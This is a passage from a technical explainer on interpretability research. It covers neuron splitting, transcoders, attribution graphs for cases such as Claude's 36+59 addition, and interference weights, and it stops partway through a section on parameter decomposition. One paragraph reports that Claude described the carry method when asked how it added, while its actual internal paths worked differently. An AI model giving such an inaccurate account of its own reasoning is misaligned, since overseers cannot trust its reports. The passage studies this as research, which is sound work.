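Most of this evidence comes from image networks, but two studies have extended the approach to text. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) multiplied each number a neuron in GPT-2 small receives by the corresponding weight and clustered the results. The clusters were tighter and further apart than when he left out the weights, and one neuron in the seventh layer split into six recognisable behaviours. Bağcı and colleagues applied DUNE to two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B. At one layer of Gemma, another model predicted how strongly DUNE's subunits would activate on new text better than it did for any alternative tested. Some learned features did better on three other standard tests, and the rankings changed at another layer and in Qwen.

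The transformer's layout also changes what a "path" is. Because a neuron in GPT-2 reads from the residual stream, Foote's clusters show which parts of the stream activated it, but not which heads or layers put them there. In transformers, DUNE splits each dimension of what an MLP layer adds to the stream, but does not split the layer's neurons.

### Choosing the number of meanings

K-means returns k clusters whether or not the data contains them. With k set to 2, PURE divides a neuron with one meaning in half and merges two of the meanings of a neuron with three. Dreyer and colleagues found examples of such merging. HDBSCAN and Foote's algorithm infer the number of clusters, but both have a setting that influences the result. For HDBSCAN, it is the minimum cluster size. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted such settings to get as many subunits as the competing methods had features, aiming for about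 25 per original unit in Gemma. When DUNE divides one unit into 24 subunits, that number partly reflects the target. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) extracts directions from a neuron's weight vector, one per round, and runs 50 rounds on every neuron rather than estimating the number for each.

Rare meanings are easy to miss. In one of Foote's neurons, examples of the main behaviour outnumbered those of a second by almost 50 to 1. A 100-image sample like PURE's would contain about two examples of such a meaning. Sampling only the strongest activations makes this worse if the second meaning activates the neuron weakly. Foote therefore took the first 100 examples above 75% of the neuron's maximum activation, not the top 100. DUNE's main experiment uses the 400,000 strongest activations, but with a minimum cluster size of 1,000 it can't find a meaning that accounts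 for less than 0.25% of them. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) associates each concept with a range of activation values instead of clustering.

### When the neurons below are shared too

All these methods depend on the layer below to distinguish the meanings. If one lower neuron detected both fur and wheels and supplied the whole input, all four photos in the toy case would have the same attribution vector, and the neuron above would appear to have one meaning. The researcher would have to split the lower neuron first, and perhaps the one below that.

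Partial sharing causes a subtler problem. Suppose three lower neurons contribute (5, 5, 0) on cats and (0, 5, 5) on cars. The vectors form two clean clusters, but the middle neuron contributes equally to both, so DUNE gives each subunit half of that neuron's weight. The cat subunit then outputs 7.5 on a cat and 2.5 on a car, so it still responds to cars a third as strongly as to cats, even though the clustering succeeded.

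Splitting neurons one at a time also leaves features fragmented when they are spread across many neurons. In the InceptionV1 example, a layer spreads its car feature over many dog neurons. Splitting each of these would produce many separate car subunits, and Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that DUNE creates such duplicates. Merging similar subunits could remove the duplicates, but the merged network would no longer match the original exactly.

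Finally, a neuron's inputs may not show how later circuits use it. In the earlier four-component example, A feeds C when the model names the indirect object and D when it closes a quotation mark. If the same inputs activate A in both cases, its attribution vectors form a single cluster, and the method does not separate the two circuits. It would also miss the parallel route through B, because it examines only the paths into A.

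## Replacing neurons with learned features

Other methods train a larger set of new units to replace a network's neurons, rather than splitting the neurons themselves. The aim is for each unit to represent one feature. Researchers then trace circuits through the new units. Because these circuits describe the replacement units, researchers also have to check that the original network works the same way.

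### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector x, converts it into a much longer list of features f, and tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Each row of E is a feature's encoder vector, the direction that activates it, and each column of D is a feature's decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises feature activity, so the SAE learns to rebuild each activation from a few features. Since an SAE can have more features than there are neurons, researchers can use it to look for features in superposition.

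SAEs are hard to use for tracing circuits because they describe what a layer represents, not how it computes. Suppose features a and b feed an MLP neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1). Raising a from 0 to 1 has no effect when b is 0, but adds 1 to the neuron's output when b is 1. The strength of the connection from a to the next layer's features therefore depends on b.

A transcoder has the same form, but it reads the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output y, so its loss is ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The nonlinearity now sits inside each feature. Between a feature in one layer and a feature in a later one there is only the residual stream, which adds things up. The direct connection from feature i to feature j is therefore a fixed number, the dot product of i's decoder vector and j's encoder vector. On a given input, i contributes that number times its own activation. (Many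 of these fixed connections never matter on real inputs, which is a problem in its own right.)

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes this as separating the part of a circuit that depends on the input from the part that stays the same on every input. Its transcoders, trained on language models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, did at least as well as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

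### Writing to several layers

Transformers often strengthen the same feature over several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer then lists it again and again. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, addressed this with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations and the predicted MLP output are:

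a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

JumpReLU outputs zero below a learned threshold and passes its input through unchanged above it. All layers train together on one loss:

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over all features. The vector dᵢ is feature i's decoder vectors for all layers joined end to end, and c is a constant. Tanh rises and then levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty therefore depends mostly on how many features are active.

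Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The research model's largest CLT had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Haiku's largest had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token and an error of about 21.7%. When the 10-million-feature CLT replaced all of the research model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, where the model was at least 80% confident.

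### Building an attribution graph

Because the full substitute is so inaccurate, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt they study. From it they derive an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the output on that prompt. The procedure has six steps:

1. **Freeze the attention.** Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from every other. Record also the numbers by which the model divides the stream to keep its size in check. Treat all of these as constants from now on.
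2. **Add the errors back.** Replace the MLPs with CLT features. At each token and layer, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's prediction.
3. **List the nodes.** These are the active features, the prompt's token embeddings, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens.
4. **Calculate the edges.** The edge from source s to target t is A = aₛ × w, where aₛ is the source's activation and w adds up every linear path from s to t, whether directly along the residual stream or through attention heads with their patterns frozen.
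5. **Prune.** Keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains.
6. **Group.** Combine features that play the same role on this prompt into "supernodes", by hand.

After step 2, the corrected model's output matches the original's exactly. The error terms make up any difference, however bad the CLT is, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right.

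Suppose a feature receives 2 from one source (activation 4, weight 0.5), 3 from another and 1 from an error node. These edges add up to 6, the feature's exact input before its threshold. To measure influence, the procedure takes the absolute values of each node's incoming edges and divides them by their total, so the three sources supply 33%, 50% and 17%. If the feature supplies half of the output's input, the first source has an influence of about 17% on the output through this path. Adding up paths of every length gives A + A² + A³ + …, or (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where A is now the matrix of these normalised edges. Pruning on this measure typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 edges.

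The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by intervening on that model. They usually set a group of features to the negative of their normal activations and write the changed output into a chosen range of layers. They hold all other MLP outputs in that range fixed and freeze the attention patterns throughout the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, point out that later features inside the range are guaranteed to change as the graph's direct edges predict, so they give the most weight to changes in the model's final output. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several ranges and report the one with the largest effect, which also biases the results towards success.

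### Two paths to 36 + 59

The best-known separation of parallel circuits with this method concerns addition. Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. In the attribution graph, one path estimates how large the sum is while another works out its last digit:

| Stage | Size path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the numbers | One is near 36, the other near 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
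| Lookup | "About 36 plus about 60" | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The model then combines the results. If the size path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only candidate that ends in 5. The fuller graph contains a third path of intermediate precision, and the 18-layer model has a less clear version of the same structure.

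The lookup stage is needed because a feature adds up its inputs before applying its threshold. Suppose one feature read the two numbers directly and fired for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its combined input for those two sums would equal its combined input for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since the same four numbers are involved. If both sums in the first pair exceed the threshold, at least one in the second pair must too, so the feature would also fire for a sum of 4 or 6. Detecting "the sum is 5" in general therefore takes an intermediate step.

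Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by reversing features in each. Reversing "ends in 6" or "ends in 9" suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, including the feature for a sum near 92. Reversing the approximate size of either number suppressed the size path but not the last-digit path. When they reversed "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9, but reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Reversing the "6 plus 9" lookup feature spread the model's answers over a range of about 5.

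This is fairly good evidence that the paths are distinct, because the researchers could disrupt each one without affecting the other much. Each path supplies part of the answer, so neither is just a backup. Earlier work on individual neurons had also found that models add by combining rough heuristics, so this finding doesn't depend entirely on CLTs. But when asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

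The graph doesn't explain the attention patterns that carry information from the two numbers to the "=" sign, and since the interventions also froze these patterns, they couldn't reveal any interaction between the paths through attention. Nobody has explained the answer of 91 either. The diagram also leaves out features that the task requires but that seemed uninteresting, such as "this is a maths problem". Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can plot each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. When they had only ordinary text, they mistook the "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5.

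A less detailed case from the 18-layer model has a similar structure. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path runs from the word "sport" and favours sports in general, while another runs from Jordan's name and favours basketball. Suppressing either path greatly lowered the score for "basketball" but had a comparatively small effect on the other path.

The addition features also show why a component with one clear function can belong to more than one circuit. Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 plus 9" feature active in astronomical tables, where the model predicts when a measurement will end, and in academic citations. For instance, volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* is dated 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When they replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. In "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 both push the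 model towards saying "9" and help it to reach 27. Such a feature does the same calculation each time, but circuits with different purposes use the result. To separate those circuits, a researcher who has found the feature must still find out which connections each one uses.

### A circuit that researchers had already studied

A task with a known circuit provides a different check. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this behavior to MLP neurons that together lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* looks for the same circuit with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of 589,824 features, of which about 79 are active per token. When the CLT replaced the MLPs,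 59% of the predicted tokens matched those of the original model.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, built the graph from the 1711 prompt and picked out the features with the most influence on the ten likeliest answers. It then varied the starting year and calculated how much each feature directly raised or lowered every possible answer. Many of the top features favoured large numbers, in line with the earlier account. But the two circuits also differ in several ways:

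- Some leading features hardly depend on the starting year. The most influential one for the answer "18" favours years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it can raise the score of 62 even when the war began in 90.
- Others work only in a narrow range. One is active for starting years from 6 to 14 and favours answers from about 10 to 30. Another responds only to 11.
- Some follow other numerical patterns. One favours even answers after odd starting years and, in ordinary text, fires just before the second half of contrasts such as "pros and cons". Another favours multiples of 5.
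- One fairly influential feature works against the task by favouring small years.

The narrow features look more like entries in a lookup table than parts of one general comparison. It isn't clear which account is closer to what GPT-2 does, because many narrow features could together imitate a few broad neurons. Goodfire selected its features from a single prompt, while the earlier study pooled many prompts, and Goodfire suggests that pooling might remove some of the distractors. Goodfire also measured each feature's direct effect in isolation, which may explain why some features behaved differently in ordinary text. Because the comparison relied on these calculated effects rather than interventions, it can't establish which account is closer. The replication does show that a CLT can find relevant features with much less manual work than the original study needed.

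### How many features make one circuit

Feature splitting makes it hard to count circuits in such a graph. A single feature in a small SAE or transcoder can split into several more specific features in a larger one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature fired on only some of the prompts, and these features became more specific as the CLT grew.

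A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. A feature for US cities might then detect all of them except New York and Los Angeles.

Both problems make parallel circuits harder to separate. Two paths through two "during" features could be separate mechanisms, or a single mechanism that the CLT has split in two. The number of paths also depends partly on the size of the CLT. Grouping features into supernodes undoes some of the splitting, but the researcher then decides which paths count as one. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered all the cases they needed. They see more promise in hierarchical SAEs, known as "Matryoshka" SAEs, which learn general and specific features side by side.

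### What the graph leaves out

Error terms can hide part of a circuit. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to an error term stops there. On one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's words with a CLT, compared with 37% with a separate transcoder for each layer. In a worse case, Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. Two paths that look independent could also share a source hidden in the error terms.

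The graph also omits inactive features, although a circuit can work by keeping a feature off. When Haiku recognises a famous name, for example, features for known people suppress features that would otherwise make it decline to answer. To find the suppressed features, researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the made-up "Michael Batkin". This comparison works when they already suspect what to look for, but checking tens of millions of inactive features is much harder.

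A larger gap is that attribution graphs don't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because an attention head finds the token that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows only that "Sally" in the prompt led to "Sally" in the output, not why the head attended to that token. Similarly, when the model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer back to option B without showing how the model picked that option.

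In principle, the features can explain this too. A head's attention score depends on the token doing the looking and the token it looks at. If each token's vector is a sum of feature vectors dᵢ with activations aᵢ, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (dᵢᵀ M dⱼ)

Here i runs over features of the first token, j runs over features of the second, and M combines the weights the head uses to match tokens. In the "Sally" example, the important pair would be "this word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". But if each token has 100 active features, each head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of tokens.

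A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explained attention patterns through such interactions and added them to attribution graphs. Others look for a few directions that account for the attention score. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals that a model writes into tokens and that attention heads then read. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space in which heads match tokens into a few interpretable parts.

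This work leaves much less of attention unexplained, but explaining each head's pattern may not be enough to separate circuits. Attention features can themselves be in superposition, as in a toy model that *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, cites as a motivation. One circuit might then be spread over several heads, each of which is also part of other circuits.

### The right output by other steps

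A transcoder can also imitate a layer accurately while computing the result in a different way. Researchers call a substitute mechanistically faithful if it reaches the output by the same steps as the original. Transcoders have fewer ways to depart from those steps than a substitute trained only on the final answer, because they must match the real output at every layer. But *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a preliminary note, shows that a transcoder can still be unfaithful within a single layer.

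Olah's layer computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately, using ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Transcoders trained on random sparse inputs learned these same functions. He then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. Even at a rate of only 5%, the transcoder learned an extra feature, absent from the original layer, that detects p and outputs p. It learned this feature because the sparsity penalty favors handling p with one feature instead of three.

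Suppose the new feature outputs p × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). On p itself, this gives the correct value, ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, for each of the first three outputs. But if the first input drops to 0.9, the original layer outputs 0.9, 1 and 1, while the feature outputs 0.9 for all three. The transcoder has merged three parallel calculations into one, and a researcher who compared outputs only on p would not notice.

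Small changes to the input do reveal the false feature. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's, and the false feature disappeared, although some of the remaining features were slightly off. The penalty has two limitations. A transcoder can adjust its Jacobian with features that are barely active but have large weights. A layer in superposition also has small entries in its Jacobian that come from neurons shared between features, and a good transcoder shouldn't copy those.

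Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can also misrepresent a model by skipping steps in its computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a toy model that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. The model's first layer computes the two XORs and its second layer combines them. The CLT reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features memorised the input combinations and wrote the final answer directly.

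The loss encourages this because an active feature can write to extra layers with little added penalty. Suppose a feature has activation 1, c is 1, and it writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. Concatenated into one vector, these have length √4 = 2, so the penalty is tanh(2), or about 0.96. Four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total penalty of 4 × tanh(1), or about 3.05. The researchers suggest penalising each layer's decoder vector separately, but hadn't tested this systematically.

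They also found a possible case in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, which completes a phrase from a standard software licence with the word "sell". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph showed a general circuit for present-tense verbs alongside a memorised one, but with a CLT it showed only the memorised one. Weakening the verb features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up, which suggests that the general circuit is real. But nobody knows the model's true circuit, so the CLT graph could still be correct for the memorised text. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar risk when switching to a CLT made a chain vanish in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other.

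They also measured faithfulness more broadly in their 18-layer model. One feature's influence on another in the graph was a good predictor of the effect of ablating the first, with a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change to the original model and its corrected substitute, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Single links in an attribution graph are therefore more trustworthy than the long chains needed to show that two circuits stay separate from input to output.

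## Connections that belong to no circuit

Even if a transcoder found a perfect set of features, each with a single meaning, those features would still have to interact through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. Unrelated features therefore end up connected. Anyone reading circuits from the connections has to separate these accidental ones from the ones the network uses.

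### How a narrow stream creates connections

A virtual weight is the fixed number that connects one transcoder feature directly to a later one. It is the dot product of the first feature's decoder vector and the second's encoder vector. If the encoder vectors are the rows of a matrix E and the decoder vectors are the columns of a matrix D, the product V = ED contains all the virtual weights. Elhage and colleagues introduced the idea for whole layers, multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of any later one.

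With 4,096 features on each side and a stream of 256 dimensions, V has 16.8 million entries, while E and D together contain only about 2.1 million numbers. Training therefore can't set the entries of V independently, and strengthening one connection also changes others.

A stream with two dimensions is enough to show the effect. Suppose three features detect French text, chemistry and computer code, and write the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three later features promote words of each kind. They read along (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), because the French circuit happens to need only a weak connection. The virtual weights are:

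| | To French words | To chemistry words | To code words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From French** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **From chemistry** | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| **From code** | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |

The network needs only the three diagonal weights. But the weight from code to chemistry words is 0.8, larger than the one the French circuit depends on. A researcher who kept only the five largest weights would delete the French circuit and keep the link from code to chemistry.

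Different reading directions would not solve the problem. To respond to neither French nor code, the chemistry reader would have to be perpendicular to both of their vectors, and in two dimensions only the zero vector is. Thresholds can still limit the interference, as can other paths that suppress chemistry words whenever the text is code. Shrinking the 0.8 would then do little to reduce the training loss.

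Chris Olah described this as "weight superposition" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. He showed that the overlap between two connections is the overlap of their sources times the overlap of their targets. If the sources overlap by 0.6 and the targets by 0.8, the connections overlap by 0.48. He also noticed that overlapping weights can sometimes help each other. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a similar effect in which a network can arrange the directions of features that tend to occur together so that they reinforce each other. Overlap alone therefore doesn't show that a connection is unwanted.

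### Two definitions of an interference weight

An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour and exists because circuits share limited space. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) saw signs of such weights when they extracted features from a one-layer language model and looked at the features' connections to the output tokens. One feature detected base64, a way of writing data as text, and its sensible connections overlapped in size with its apparently meaningless ones.

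Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced this pattern in a network whose correct connections they knew. They generated data from the rule y = ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a sparse matrix linking 128 inputs to 128 outputs. They then trained a network to imitate the rule through a layer of only 16 dimensions:

y′ = ReLU(W_up W_down x + b)

The product W_up W_down contains the virtual weights, which can be compared with A. As with the base64 feature, real and interference weights overlapped in size. A simpler version, where each output only had to copy one input, used two networks trained from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

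Two definitions of interference have been proposed. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, which is the value it would have if the features didn't have to share dimensions. The second counts a virtual weight as interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it about the same. Suppose the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.7. Under the first definition, the difference of 0.3 is interference. Under the second, none of the weight is interference, because removing it raises the loss.

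Both definitions are too expensive for large models, since a transcoder with 30 million features has hundreds of trillions of possible connections. Ameisen and colleagues used a cheaper substitute, which multiplies each virtual weight by the source's average activation, weighted by how active the target is:

V × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the source and the target, and E[·] is an average over many tokens. If two features are never active together, their score is zero however large the virtual weight. In the 18-layer model, this score removed many unrelated features from the top connections of a "say a game name" feature and kept the link to a feature about ultimate frisbee. However, it gave high scores to some extremely small virtual weights, and it handles inhibition badly because a feature that switches another off is not active at the same time as its target.

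A replication of the toy model suggests that learned scores can do better. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reproduced the model's main patterns with one change, keeping W_down fixed during training. They then trained a score for every virtual weight. Each training step kept a random number of the highest-scoring weights and adjusted the scores to reduce the loss. The resulting ranking identified real weights much better than the scores that take little compute, and keeping only the top weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them. Because the method removes many weights together, it can also account for interactions that one-at-a-time removal misses. But the toy network has only 16,384 virtual weights.

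### Every connection in a small transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on English text and code. It has one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and a stream of 256 dimensions, for a total of about 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out every connection, which gave 331,350,016 virtual weights in six families:

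| From | To | Route | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current token or position | Output logit | Direct | 21.0 |
| Current token or position | Feature | Direct | 21.0 |
| Feature | Output logit | Direct | 16.8 |
| Attended token or position | Output logit | Through a head | 83.9 |
| Attended token or position | Feature | Through a head | 83.9 |
| Attending token or position | Attended token or position | Sets a head's attention | 104.9 |

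With a correction for the transcoder's errors, this expanded model gives exactly the same output as the original. Since the transformer has no normalisation step, each connection is a fixed product of matrices.

They measured two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output distribution, whether for better or worse. It approximates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight:

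effectiveness(w) = ½ E[Varₚ(a)]

Here a lists the weight's contributions to all the logits, p is the model's output probabilities, and Varₚ is the variance of those contributions when each token counts in proportion to its probability. A weight that raises every logit equally has zero effectiveness, because the probabilities stay the same. For a weight w from a source with activation s to a single logit j, the formula becomes

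½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

A large weight can therefore have almost no effect. Suppose one weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million, and another adds 0.2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.5. The first has an effectiveness of about 0.000002 nats, the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. The second has an effectiveness of about 0.005 nats, 2,500 times as much.

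Helpfulness, the measure from the toy model's second definition, is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. In the example, removing the 0.2 weight raises the loss by about 0.105 nats when its token comes next and lowers it by about 0.095 when it doesn't, so the weight is helpful only if the token comes next more than about 47.5% of the time. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a lot of text to determine the sign of a weight's helpfulness. They calculated effectiveness for every weight, using 537 million tokens, but estimated helpfulness across the whole model from random samples, using a billion tokens.

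### Completing ACETYLCHOLINE

The transformer can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". Three paths contribute to this prediction, and none ranks "E" first. The top-scoring token is "Mrs" on the direct path from the current token and its position, "ely" on the attention path, and "ATION" on the MLP path. The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that all three paths score fairly highly.

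The largest direct weight from the token "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. Other paths almost always outweigh it, so it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped far down the list. The top tokens were then "T", "E" and other plausible endings in capitals.

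This example doesn't depend on the transcoder, because both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens. It is therefore good evidence that a trained language model contains interference weights, and that they aren't just a product of badly chosen features.

The largest weights are sometimes helpful. For a feature that detects Chinese text, they favour Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But for a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights favour Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moves those weights down the list, although some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

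### How many weights matter

Helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. Effectiveness separates them better, but only at the top of the range, where all the weights are helpful. Weights in the middle are a mixture, and the least effective have almost no influence on the loss. In each family, the most effective helpful weight in the sample was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Across a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total damage from the harmful ones.

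Many weights can be removed with little effect on the model's performance. The model's loss on new text is about 3.38 nats per token. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised it by 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Pruning by size raised it far more. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original transformer. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, which is close to the original transformer's count, the model's performance dropped badly.

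A better score might not solve this, because so many weights are helpful. About 48% of the sampled weights had positive average helpfulness. Many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but the clearly helpful weights still number in the tens of millions across the model. Turner and colleagues estimate that preserving 90% of the total benefit would take about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, and that preserving 99% would take 13.6%, or 45 million. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so they could be wrong if the weights interact. Finding the right 8 million would also mean calculating helpfulness for every weight, which takes a lot of compute even for a model of this size.

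### Reading circuits from the weights

A large virtual weight between two features means that one would influence the other if both mattered on the same input, which may never happen. Two circuits with large weights between them may be independent in practice, and a small weight may be essential to a circuit. A researcher has to check a connection's effect on real text before including it in a circuit.

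Even a real effect can mislead if another path cancels it. One feature in the one-layer model fires on line breaks in code, yet its largest positive direct weights come from token positions. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant amount, so position doesn't determine when the feature fires. Attention signals that the text is code on spaces as well as line breaks, but strong negative weights from the space tokens keep the feature off on spaces. These negative weights ranked near the top by both effectiveness and helpfulness.

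Researchers also can't delete a single virtual weight from the original network, because no single parameter corresponds to it. In the two-dimensional example, removing the 0.8 weight from code to chemistry would mean moving one of the two vectors, which would change other connections too. Researchers can remove the connection by itself only in the expanded model.

Both measures also depend on the text used to calculate them. A connection with no effect on ordinary text could matter on an unusual input. One hypothesis is that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think safety research can probably ignore most interference weights when studying a model's goals, but they aren't fully convinced.

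A one-layer model has only one set of features, so it can't show whether interference builds up as features feed other features over many layers. Its tokens and logits have known meanings, whereas most connections in a larger model have a learned feature at each end, and either feature could be wrong. The loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have changed the amount of interference. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many pairs of features with virtual weights between them were never active together across millions of tokens. That is consistent with interference, but nobody has measured how those weights affect the loss.

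The number of helpful weights also depends on the units they connect. Turner and colleagues note that some transcoder features were polysemantic and that the four attention heads probably were too. They suspect that changing the units would reduce the number of weights more than improving the pruning score would. For example, if the model treats all French words alike, units that represent single tokens need a separate weight for each word, while a unit that represents French might need only one.

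## Splitting the weights: how parameter decomposition works

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights rather than its neurons or activations. It writes the weights as a sum of pieces, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. Researchers can subtract a piece from the original network and run the remaining network, which they can't do with a virtual weight. The approach also suits the circuits-in-superposition construction, whose weight matrices are already sums of this kind.

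However, there are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum, and most of them reveal nothing about circuits, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. Mostly the same researchers have proposed three versions of the method since January 2025, each later one meant to fix faults in the one before.

### What the pieces should be like

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and split it into pieces. Each piece is a list of the same length and can have nonzero entries anywhere in the network. If a model stores the fact that the sky is blue in a few neurons in each of several layers, a single piece could contain all the weights involved. Removing that piece should change the output on prompts that depend on this fact and leave all other outputs unchanged.

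They set three aims:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few pieces as possible on any one input.
- Each piece is as simple as possible, meaning that it involves few layers and few directions.

Without all three aims, useless decompositions would qualify. Treating the whole network as one piece meets the first two aims, but that piece isn't simple. Making each weight a separate piece meets the first and third, but every input then needs a huge number of pieces. If the pieces didn't have to add up to the original weights, they could describe a different network that happens to give the same outputs. Researchers call the first aim faithfulness, though it concerns the weights as well as the behaviour.

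The toy model that stores five features in two dimensions illustrates a good decomposition. Its matrix W has two rows and five columns, one column per feature. When only the third feature is on, the model uses only the third column. The natural pieces are therefore five matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. Each has rank one, so it reads from one input direction and writes to one output direction. Standard factorisations such as singular value decomposition can't find these five pieces, because W has rank two and they return at most two pieces.

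### Choosing pieces by attribution

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains its pieces in three steps:

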